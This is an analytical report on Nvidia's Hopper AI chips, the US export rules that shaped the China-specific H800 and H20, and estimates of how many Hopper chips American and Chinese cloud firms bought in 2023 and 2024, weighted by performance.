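# Nvidia Hopper Chips at Chinese and American Cloud Firms in 2023 and 2024, With Smuggled Chips Counted

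## What are Hopper chips, and which versions could Chinese firms buy?

Hopper is a generation of AI chips that the American company Nvidia began selling in late 2022. It consists of the H100, an upgrade called the H200, and two weaker versions, the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia made for China because US export rules barred the full-strength chips from that market. Hopper chips were the ones large AI developers wanted for most of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that the H100 and H200 made up about 80% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in those two years.

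A count of Hopper chips is a poor guide to what a buyer got because the versions differ so much. An H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but reads from its memory faster than the H100 does.

### What the chips do and who buys them

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do matrix multiplication very quickly. This operation, which multiplies large grids of numbers together and adds up the results, makes up most of the computation in modern AI models. Few of the multiplications depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) already had this design for drawing images, so AI developers adopted them. Nvidia has since added circuits that do only matrix multiplication and stacks of high-bandwidth memory that keep those circuits supplied with numbers, two features that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large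 Language Models* (2026) singles out.

Firms use the chips to train and run AI models. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of text or images and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Running the finished model to answer users' prompts is called inference.

A large model needs more than one chip for either job, partly because of memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) analyses a 671-billion-parameter model of the type released by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of seven H20s and leave no room for working data. The system analysed in the paper uses sixteen H20s.

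Training needs far more chips than that, because one chip would take lifetimes to do the arithmetic. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that developers gather as much computing power as they can and run it all at once for a long period. DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, while the Colossus data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, the world's largest in late 2025, held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. Each chip in such a cluster works on part of the problem and must keep exchanging partial results with the others. A chip waiting for its neighbours' results does no useful work, so the speed of the links between chips can matter as much as the speed of the chips.

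Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centres at the largest scale. The American ones are Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the Chinese ones are ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Some, such as Amazon and Alibaba, rent much of their capacity to other companies, so the firm that buys a chip may not be the one that uses it. Meta has bought chips mostly for its own products.

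### The four versions compared

The table gives the figures for the version of each chip that goes into large AI servers, which usually hold eight chips.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Link speed (GB per second) | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | Late 2022 to late 2025, outside China |
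| H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | From 2024, outside China |
| H800 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 (trade figure) | Late 2022 to October 2023, in China |
| H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 (trade figure) | February 2024 to April 2025, in China |

The H100 and H200 rows come from Nvidia's specification pages, with one correction. Nvidia lists an 8-bit speed of 3,958 for both chips, but according to a footnote in its H100 datasheet, the speed is half that without "sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros, and it works only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Most comparisons, and the US export rules, use the lower figure, known as the dense speed. Dividing the H20's dense speed by the H100's sparse speed makes the H20 look half as fast as it is.

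Link speeds can be misleading in a similar way. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, lists 450 GB per second for the chip that Nvidia rates at 900, because SemiAnalysis counts traffic in one direction and Nvidia counts both.

The arithmetic and memory figures for the two China chips are datasheet values that Liu collected. Official information on the H20 is scarce. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer posting as 12150073 could not find an official datasheet and was referred to the sales team. Resellers' pages are a poor substitute. Viperatech, for example, lists the H20 at up to 900 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about six times what Liu's 8-bit figure implies. Tests on a working H20 cluster give Liu's numbers some support, since the chips reached 89% of their rated 8-bit speed and 81% of their rated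 memory bandwidth. The two link speeds marked in the table are commonly quoted in the trade but do not come from a public Nvidia datasheet.

### October 2022: a limit on links, and the H800

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for the first time. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the rule covered a chip only if it could both exchange data with other hardware at 600 GB per second or more and reach a total processing performance of 4,800 or more.

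Total processing performance, or TPP, is a measure of arithmetic that allows for the size of the numbers involved:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

Specification sheets already count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so TPP is the listed dense speed times the number of bits. For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit. The result is almost the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip processes these longer numbers at half the speed.

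Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could sell a chip that missed one of them. It made the H800 by slowing the H100's links while leaving its 8-bit arithmetic and memory unchanged. The H800's links run at 400 GB per second and its standard connection to the rest of the server adds 128, for a total of 528, which is under the limit of 600. Nvidia also cut the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but very little for AI. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, Nvidia slowed only the links and sold that version in China as the A800.

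The H800 was therefore weaker only when many chips had to work together, and even then its owners could recover some of the lost performance. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, DeepSeek made up for the slow links by changing how it divided work among its chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the A800 and H800 "barely downgraded" and blames the design of the rule. That seems fair as far as arithmetic goes, because the limit left the H800's TPP unchanged at 15,832. It did little to restrict buyers who could write good software.

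### October 2023: a limit on arithmetic, and the H20

The revised rule of October 2023 closed this route by dropping the link-speed condition. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a chip under export control, which ended sales of the H800. The rule also introduced a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and sold them together, because splitting a chip lowers the TPP of each piece but not its density.

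Del Sozzo and colleagues list the thresholds as they stood in the January 2025 text of the rule. A chip falls under the stricter category in either of these cases:

- its TPP is at least 4,800
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92

A second category catches weaker chips:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of at least 1,600, with density from 3.2 up to 5.92

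The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 limit. If it has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.91, below the 3.2 limit. So none of the four tests restricts the H20, but at least one would if the chip were much faster.

*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) gave the H20's specifications on 9 November 2023, within weeks of the new rule. Nvidia had samples by then and planned mass production within a month.

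The rule did not limit the memory attached to a finished chip, and Nvidia gave the H20 20% more memory than the H100 and 19% more memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads memory). This affects inference, which has two stages. In the first, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed usually limits its speed. In the second, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it has to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the conversation so far from memory, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

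Liu's calculation shows that the second stage uses much more of a chip's memory bandwidth than of its arithmetic capacity. The DeepSeek-type model, answering 64 users at once, needs about 11 arithmetic operations for every byte it reads from memory. An H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and an H100 can do about 590. When the H20's memory is working at 80% of its limit, its arithmetic units are therefore only 12% busy. By the same formula, an H100 would use about 1.5% of its arithmetic capacity, so nearly all its extra arithmetic power would sit idle during this stage.

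These two stages probably explain why published estimates of the H20's performance conflict. Patel and colleagues put it more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models, which is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, which republishes reporting by Nikkei Asia, gives it only 20% of the H100's inference capability, which is close to the ratio of their arithmetic speeds. Performance would be nearer to KrASIA's figure for a service with long prompts and short answers, and nearer to Patel and colleagues' figure for one that writes long answers.

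The H20 is a poor chip for training, but firms have trained models on it. Tencent used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a language model that *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) ranks alongside the best open models of its time. Tencent would have needed six or seven H20s to match the computing power of one H100, and would have had more links between chips to manage.

### When each chip was on sale

According to Epoch AI, the H100 was shipping by October 2022, the month of the first US export rule, so Chinese firms had almost no chance to buy it lawfully. Lenovo Press's product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU*, lists the chip as unavailable in China, Hong Kong and Macau and directs customers there to the H800. The H200 followed in 2024 and was also off limits to China throughout the period, although Washington announced in December 2025 that it would allow some sales.

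Chinese firms could buy the H800 for about a year at most. Epoch AI says sales began in late 2022, while the hardware site Technical City, in *H800 SXM5*, lists a release date of 21 March 2023, which would shorten the window to seven months. Technical City gets the chip's memory bandwidth wrong, so its date deserves little weight, but sales in the first few months may well have been small.

After the October 2023 rule, Chinese firms could not lawfully buy any Hopper chip until the H20 began shipping in February 2024. H20 sales continued until the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. All of China's lawful Hopper purchases in 2023 were therefore H800s, which are nearly as powerful as the H100, and all of those in 2024 were H20s.

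### Counting in H100-equivalents

To add up such different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk, following Epoch AI, defines it as a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. For the H20 this gives:

296 / 1,979 = 0.15

A million H20s therefore count as about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The H200 and the H800 each count as exactly 1, even though the H200 has more memory than the H100 and the H800 has slower links.

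Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic speed and on the links between chips, while inference, or running the model to answer users, depends mostly on memory bandwidth. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 119% of its memory bandwidth. Measuring chips by arithmetic speed therefore undervalues the H20 for inference, while measuring them by memory bandwidth would overvalue it for training.

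Epoch AI estimates that the H20 sold for $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024, against $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200. Chinese firms thus paid over 40% as much for a chip with 15% of the computing speed. Some of that premium must be because they couldn't lawfully buy a better Nvidia chip, and some was probably for the memory.

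## How many Hopper chips did each cloud firm buy in 2023 and 2024?

Nvidia does not publish how many chips each customer buys, and the customers seldom do. Most of the available counts are estimates by Omdia, a technology consultancy. By its count, the five American hyperscalers bought about 450,000 Hoppers in 2023 and 1.2 million in 2024. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba bought 105,000 between them in 2023, and ByteDance and Tencent bought about 460,000 in 2024.

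| Firm | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 485,000 |
| Meta | 150,000 | 224,000 |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 50,000 | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| ByteDance | not reported | about 230,000 |
| Tencent | 50,000 | about 230,000 |
| Baidu | 30,000 | not reported |
| Alibaba | 25,000 | not reported |

The 2023 figures come from Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* (2023). The 2024 figures, except Oracle's, come from a Financial Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, a forum post that reproduces a report by The Register, puts Oracle's 2024 total at 163,000 GPUs. AMD made 23% of those, which leaves about 125,000 Hoppers.

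A few companies other than the hyperscalers bought nearly as many. Omdia estimates that CoreWeave, a cloud start-up, bought 40,000 Hoppers in 2023. It estimates that Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla together bought about 200,000 in 2024, according to the trade site DCD.

### Do the 2023 figures cover a quarter or a year?

Omdia's 2023 list came out in late November of that year. Omdia's own write-up, *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, by Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis, separately estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million H100s and A100s in total in the third quarter. Some reporters merged the list with this estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* presented the list as third-quarter sales, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* reported that Google and Amazon each bought 50,000 H100s in a single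 quarter. Others read the list as the year's purchases. SiliconANGLE's *Demand for AI sparks increase in data center server spending* (2023) and Maruccia's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* both reported that Microsoft and Meta would receive their 150,000 by the end of the year.

The yearly reading is right because the list has too many chips for one quarter. Nine of its buyers (the eight hyperscalers with a 2023 figure, plus CoreWeave) account for 595,000 Hoppers, which is more than Omdia's total for the third quarter even though that total includes the older A100. At $27,000 each, the low end of the H100 price range that Epoch AI uses for 2023, those chips would have cost about $16 billion. Nvidia's data centre business took in only $14.5 billion that quarter, including revenue from A100s and networking equipment.

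Omdia's figures are about the right size for a year's supply of H100s. Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave account for 490,000 on its list, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* reported a Financial Times forecast of 550,000 for the whole of 2023.

Omdia's later work is consistent with 150,000 being Microsoft's total for all of 2023. Omdia described Microsoft's 485,000 Hoppers in 2024 as more than triple the 2023 number, and 485,000 is 3.2 times 150,000. If Microsoft had bought 150,000 in the third quarter alone, its 2023 total would have been higher and the multiple smaller.

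CoreWeave disclosed that it ended 2023 with 53,000 GPUs of all kinds. Epoch AI estimates from the company's power capacity that it added about 44,000 H100s that year, compared with Omdia's figure of 40,000.

Omdia's 2023 list was partly a forecast because Omdia compiled it with most of the last quarter still to come. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 47% of the year's H100s in that quarter, so the 2023 figures could easily be somewhat low.

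### ByteDance in 2023

Wallstreetcn's account of the list has no figure for ByteDance. This gap matters because ByteDance was the largest Chinese buyer of AI servers in 2022. The research firm TrendForce estimated that ByteDance made 6.2% of the world's purchases that year and Tencent made 2.3%, according to TechPowerUp.

The nearest substitute is an order figure from the Chinese press. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* reports that ByteDance had ordered about 100,000 A100s and H800s for around $1 billion by some point in 2023, or about $10,000 a chip. Epoch AI cites the same price for the A800, the China version of the A100, and $25,000 to $35,000 for the H800. So unless the reported sum is badly off, nearly all of the chips ordered were from the generation before Hopper.

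Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s, all in 2023. By Omdia's numbers, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba bought 105,000 of those, which leaves 11,000 for ByteDance and every other Chinese buyer, including DeepSeek. The H800 total is uncertain because Nvidia never reported it and Epoch AI inferred it from China's share of Nvidia's revenue. The upper ends of Epoch AI's quarterly ranges add up to 144,000, which would leave 39,000 for the other buyers. ByteDance probably bought between a few thousand and 40,000 Hopper chips in 2023.

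### What the 2024 Chinese figures contain

The Financial Times report said that the 230,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent included the much slower H20, but much of the coverage left this out. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) ranked the two firms directly behind Microsoft without mentioning the H20. *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (TMTPOST, 2024) described the chips as H100s and H200s, which Chinese firms could not legally buy. The report's word "including" leaves room for a few other Hoppers, but the great majority must have been H20s. ByteDance bought slightly more chips than Meta in 2024, 230,000 to 224,000, but most of ByteDance's were the slower H20.

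The 2024 reports omit Alibaba and Baidu, and the other figures give only loose limits on what they bought. According to the forum post's version of the Omdia estimates, the 12 largest customers bought over two million Hoppers. The seven hyperscalers with a 2024 figure, plus xAI and Tesla, bought about 1.86 million. If "over two million" means 2.0 to 2.1 million, the other large buyers shared only 140,000 to 240,000. CoreWeave was surely one of them, since it added 197,000 GPUs in 2024. That would leave almost none for Alibaba and Baidu.

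Alibaba probably bought more Hoppers in 2024 than Omdia's total allows, perhaps a hundred thousand or more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 963,000 H20s that year. Subtracting 460,000 for ByteDance and Tencent leaves about 500,000 for the rest of China, and Alibaba is the obvious candidate for a good part of those. KrASIA reported that in early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for around one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible. The firms feared a ban at the time, so the request is weak evidence of Alibaba's exact share in 2024, but it makes a tiny purchase that year hard to believe.

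### How Omdia and Epoch AI arrive at their numbers

Omdia bases its estimates on companies' published capital spending, server shipments, and supply chain information. Capital spending limits how much a firm can have paid for chips, and server shipments help show where the chips went. The press reports give the estimates without error ranges, and Nvidia declined to comment on the estimates.

Omdia's estimate of total spending on Nvidia is close to Nvidia's revenue. Omdia estimated that companies would spend $229 billion on servers in 2024 and that 43% of the money, or about $98 billion, would go to Nvidia. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related software was $102 billion in its nearest financial year, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. This comparison doesn't show whether Omdia divided the chips correctly among buyers.

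Omdia's record on individual quarters is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter* reported an Omdia estimate of more than 300,000 H100s for the second quarter of 2023, about twice Epoch AI's figure. Omdia's estimate looks too high given Nvidia's data centre revenue of $10.3 billion that quarter. At $27,000 each, 300,000 H100s would have brought in $8.1 billion, and China, then about 19% of data centre sales, would have added another $2 billion. That would leave almost nothing for A100s sold outside China or for networking.

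Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's accounts instead. For each quarter, it takes the revenue from AI computing, subtracts a little for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip types using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then divides by an estimated price per chip. The H20, for example, brought in about 13% of the $102 billion in computing revenue, or $13.3 billion. At about $12,200 each, that would be 1.09 million chips for the financial year. The full model, which goes quarter by quarter and converts to calendar dates, gives 963,000 for 2024. Adding up the quarterly limits gives a range of roughly 740,000 to 1.25 million. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report that analysts estimated about one million.

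The model's estimates for unrestricted chips are about 889,000 H100s in 2023 and 2.67 million H100s and H200s in 2024. The often-quoted figure of 2.7 million Hoppers for 2024 is the second estimate rounded, so it excludes H20s. With H20s included, the 2024 total is about 3.6 million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold four million Hoppers outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million, about 7% more. Huang's figures of four million chips and $100 billion in sales may both be heavily rounded.

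### Do the two sets of estimates agree?

To split sales among American buyers, Epoch AI takes each firm's share of Nvidia's revenue and applies it to the chips sold outside China. It then adds a little because the largest buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the market average by this factor:

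(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Using the midpoint, Microsoft's 21% of data centre revenue in 2024 implies 0.21 × 2.67 million × 1.045, or nearly 590,000 Hoppers. The table gives estimates calculated the same way for the other firms, alongside Omdia's counts.

| Firm, 2024 | Omdia's count | Share of Nvidia's total revenue, Bloomberg analysts | Share of data centre revenue, Epoch AI | Hoppers implied by Epoch AI's share |
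|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 19% | 21% | 590,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 | 9.3% | 11% | 310,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.5% | 8% | 220,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 5.6% | 8% | 220,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 | none given | about 5% | 140,000 |

Epoch AI's counts partly depend on Omdia's. Epoch AI got its shares by averaging the Bloomberg analysts' estimates with Omdia's, after scaling Omdia's so that the five firms made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue. This kept Omdia's proportions but not its totals. The two sets of counts therefore agree on the order of the firms partly because they share data, although the Bloomberg figures alone give the same order. They differ on the total for the five firms, which is 1.2 million Hoppers in Omdia's count and about 1.48 million in Epoch AI's.

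Timing could explain around half of that gap. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, often a server maker, and the servers reach the cloud firm weeks or months later. If the lag were a full quarter, the chips arriving in 2024 would be those sold from October 2023 to September 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia sold 2.41 million chips in that period, 10% fewer than in calendar 2024. If the model also overstates sales by the 7% that Huang's figure suggests, the gap nearly closes. Both adjustments are uncertain, since the lag may be shorter and Huang was rounding.

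Nvidia's remarks about its customers fit the higher counts better. It told investors that cloud providers brought in about 45% of data centre revenue in the quarter ending July 2024, and large cloud providers about 50% in the quarter ending January 2025. Epoch AI interprets both groups as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta. By Omdia's count, those four bought 975,000 Hoppers, or 36% of the chips sold outside China. But Nvidia did not name the firms, and if it also counted smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave's 197,000 would raise the share to 44%.

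According to Epoch AI, Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year and to end the year with the computing power of 600,000. Omdia's estimate of 224,000 Hoppers bought in 2024 is well below the planned purchase, but it fits the year-end target once Meta's other chips are counted. Adding the 150,000 from 2023 gives 374,000 Hoppers. Omdia also estimates that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, which add 228,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's rate of 1.32 each, for a total of 602,000. Meta may have bought AMD chips in place of some of the planned Hoppers. But Meta never confirmed its purchases, and it may convert chips differently from Epoch AI, so the match could be partly luck.

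Omdia's 2024 counts for American firms look slightly low, by 10% to 20% at worst. Its counts for ByteDance and Tencent can't be checked the same way, because nobody has published their shares of Nvidia's revenue.

### Why TrendForce gives Chinese firms a smaller share

TrendForce counts high-end AI servers rather than Hopper chips, and its estimates of China's share are much lower. Kung (2023), in *NVIDIA Experiences Strong Cloud AI Demand but Faces Challenges in China*, estimated that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent received 6.3% of high-end AI servers in 2023 and would receive less than 4% in 2024. According to the Omdia and Epoch AI figures, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba bought about 10% of all Hoppers in 2023, and ByteDance and Tencent bought 13% in 2024.

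Most of the difference arises because TrendForce calculates each firm's share of all high-end AI servers, including those with AMD chips and with chips that cloud firms design themselves. Omdia estimates that Google bought the fewest Hoppers of the four largest American buyers, yet *High-End AI Server Demand from North America's Top Four CSPs* (Kung 2024) ranks it second with 16.6% of demand, behind Microsoft on 20.2% and ahead of Amazon on 16% and Meta on 10.8%. Google ranks higher there because servers with its own chips are counted. DIGITIMES, another industry research firm, expected servers with Google's chips to be almost a quarter of the high-end total in 2024.

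Epoch AI's tables cover about 8.5 million AI chips sold in 2024 by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. ByteDance and Tencent's 460,000 Hoppers are 5.4% of that total, compared with 13% of Hoppers alone.

The rest is probably forecast error. TrendForce made its 2024 estimate in November 2023, when Chinese cloud firms were still testing the H20, and it expected US restrictions to hold back purchases. Nvidia then sold nearly a million H20s. Even as a share of all 8.5 million chips, ByteDance and Tencent's purchases alone would exceed the 4% that TrendForce forecast for those two firms plus Alibaba and Baidu. This comparison counts chips while TrendForce counts servers, but that seems unlikely to change the result much.

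### The unit ratios

In 2023 the five American hyperscalers bought about four Hoppers for every one the Chinese cloud firms bought. The ratio is 4.3 if the Chinese total includes only Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, 3.9 if it also includes 11,000 chips for ByteDance, and 3.1 if it includes 39,000 for ByteDance.

The 2024 ratio of American to Chinese purchases is harder to pin down because Alibaba and Baidu have no count, but the best single estimate is roughly two to one. Counting only ByteDance and Tencent on the Chinese side, the ratio is 2.6 to one. If Alibaba and Baidu had bought every H20 that ByteDance and Tencent didn't, it would be 1.2 to one, which is too low because smaller Chinese companies also bought H20s. A guess of 150,000 to 250,000 chips for Alibaba and Baidu together gives a ratio between 1.7 and 2 to one, or between 2.1 and 2.4 to one with the higher American counts implied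 by Epoch AI's shares.

Comparing all buyers gives a wider gap:

| Hoppers sold, by Epoch AI's estimates | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside China (H100 and H200) | 889,000 | 2,672,000 |
| China versions (H800, then H20) | 116,000 | 963,000 |
| Ratio | 7.6 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

The top row covers the whole world outside China, including European, Gulf and other Asian buyers, so it overstates American purchases. The bottom row of chips covers only lawful sales. The number of chips bought by China grew more than eightfold from 2023 to 2024, while sales elsewhere tripled, but the H20s China bought in 2024 were far slower than the H800s it bought in 2023.

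## How large is the gap when chips are weighted by performance?

The American lead in 2023 stays at about four to one, because the H800s that Chinese firms bought that year did arithmetic as fast as H100s. The 2024 lead depends on the measure. By arithmetic speed, the five American hyperscalers bought about 17 times as much computing power as ByteDance and Tencent, and 8 times as much as all of China bought legally. By memory bandwidth, they bought about twice as much as ByteDance and Tencent and about the same as all of China. Arithmetic speed is the better measure for training a model, and memory bandwidth for generating answers with it.

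### 2023: is an H800 worth a whole H100?

An H800 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the American lead in computing power is the same as the lead in chips. It is 4.3 to one over Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, and somewhat less with ByteDance included.

This measure ignores the H800's slower links. The best public evidence of how they affect performance comes from DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them plus one that all tokens share. This design saves a lot of arithmetic but requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to its experts and back in layer after layer. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek (2024) estimated that communication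 took about as long as calculation, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent half their time waiting.

DeepSeek used software to avoid most of the waiting. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, processes one batch of data while another is in transit. A second change limits each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. Even the H800's slowed links carry about four times as much data as the network between servers, so it is faster to send a token to a server once and then pass it between the chips there. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single multiplications across several chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, attributes that choice to the H800's limited links.

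DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or 15%, to manage traffic. If that makes an H800 worth 85% of an H100, the American lead in 2023 rises from 4.3 times to about 5 times. This probably undervalues the H800, because a similar model on H100s would also need some units for traffic between servers. But the estimate leaves out the engineers' time, and firms with weaker software teams may have lost more.

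DeepSeek's training run was efficient. The main stage processed 14.8 trillion tokens of text in 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues estimate that each token required about 250 billion operations. Each H800 therefore sustained about 386 trillion operations per second, more than an H20's theoretical maximum of 296 trillion.

Model design explains most of the elevenfold difference in chip time between DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a difference sometimes cited as proof that chips matter less than they seem to. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.788 million H800-hours used for all stages of V3's training with the 30.84 million H100-hours used for Llama, which performed about as well or worse. According to Zhao and colleagues, training Llama takes 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as V3. DeepSeek's total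 also leaves out earlier research and test runs. The comparison is good evidence for mixtures of experts, but it shows little about the H800 except that its links did not prevent an efficient run.

### 2024: the same sum with H20s

An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so ByteDance's 230,000 chips shrink to:

230,000 × 296 / 1,979 = 34,400 H100-equivalents

Microsoft bought 485,000 full-strength Hoppers, which gave it 2.1 times as many chips as ByteDance and 14 times the computing power. Meta bought slightly fewer chips than ByteDance but got 6.5 times the computing power. Even Oracle, the smallest of the five American buyers, got 3.6 times ByteDance's computing power.

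For the five American firms together, the answer depends on which Chinese buyers stand on the other side.

| Chinese buyers in 2024 | H20s | H100-equivalents | American lead in chips | American lead in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Tencent | at most 460,000 | 69,000 | 2.6 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| All buyers in China | 963,000 | 144,000 | 1.2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

ByteDance and Tencent are only two of China's four hyperscalers, so comparing them with five American firms overstates the gap. Adding a guess of 150,000 to 250,000 H20s for Alibaba and Baidu gives a ratio between 11 and 13 to one. Comparing the five American firms with all of China understates the gap, because the Chinese total includes every buyer, even start-ups. If every buyer outside China is counted too, the ratio is 19 to one by Epoch AI's estimates. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the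 Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives similar totals, with a 2024 supply of 2.5 million H100s and H200s and one million H20s. A million H20s equal 150,000 H100s in performance, so the ratio by those figures is 17 to one.

The 8 to 1 figure also depends on uncertain chip counts. Epoch AI's range for H20 sales, roughly 740,000 to 1.25 million, would put the lead between 6 to 1 and 11 to 1. Using the higher American counts from the previous section raises the central figure to 10 to 1.

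Weighting by performance also makes Chinese growth look much smaller. Tencent bought 50,000 H800s in 2023 and 230,000 H20s in 2024, which is 4.6 times as many chips, but the 2024 chips had 31% less combined computing power. For China as a whole, the number of chips rose eightfold while their computing power rose 24%. The American firms' purchases grew 2.7 times over the same period.

### What was in the 230,000?

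These calculations treat the Chinese chips as H20s, but the exact mix in Omdia's figures is unknown. heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* describes the chips as H800s and H20s but gives no breakdown. On 23 October 2023, the US government told Nvidia to stop shipping H800s, so any in the 2024 count would be late deliveries or resales. Any H100s would be smuggled.

Even a small number of H800s or H100s among the 460,000 chips would matter, since one full-strength Hopper equals 6.7 H20s. If they made up a tenth of the total, ByteDance and Tencent would have had 108,000 H100-equivalents instead of 69,000, and the American lead would drop from 17-to-1 to 11-to-1. So 17-to-1 is the largest ratio consistent with Omdia's counts, and the true ratio could be noticeably lower.

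### Tencent's H20 model

The weight of 0.15 assumes that a chip's training speed is proportional to its arithmetic speed. The closest thing to a public test of this is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model like V3 and similar in scale. It has 389 billion parameters, of which each token uses 52 billion, according to Tencent's technical report, *Hunyuan-Large* (2024).

*Whack-a-Chip*, by three researchers at Berkeley, tries to work out which chips Tencent used from the code it published. The training scripts call a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, use a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and switch on a form of direct transfer between chips that Nvidia reserves for data centre products. These features narrow the field to a few chips, including the A100, H100 and H20, but they don't distinguish between these. The paper identifies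 the H20 from the project's README file, which names it.

IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that the instructions mentioning the H20 cover only fine-tuning, a short stage after the main training run. Tencent teams have also reported using A100s. Tencent likely did the main run on H20s too, but the published files don't confirm it.

The main run for Tencent's model needed about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. IFP calculates that 2,700 H20s, roughly the smallest cluster that US rules count as a supercomputer, would have taken four months at 90% of their rated 16-bit speed or nine months at 40%. It considers nine months far more realistic. DeepSeek did a job of about the same size in 54 days with fewer chips, so IFP infers that Tencent probably had a bigger cluster. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about how long Tencent was willing to wait, since the company has not disclosed the length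 of the run.

These figures allow a rough check on the H20's weight of 0.15. IFP's nine-month case uses about 6.5 times as many chip-days per operation as DeepSeek's run did, which is close to what that weight predicts. In the four-month case the multiple is about 2.9, which would make an H20 worth about a third of an H800. That case assumes 90% efficiency, which a real run is unlikely to reach, so 0.15 looks closer to the truth, although a well-tuned H20 cluster could do somewhat better.

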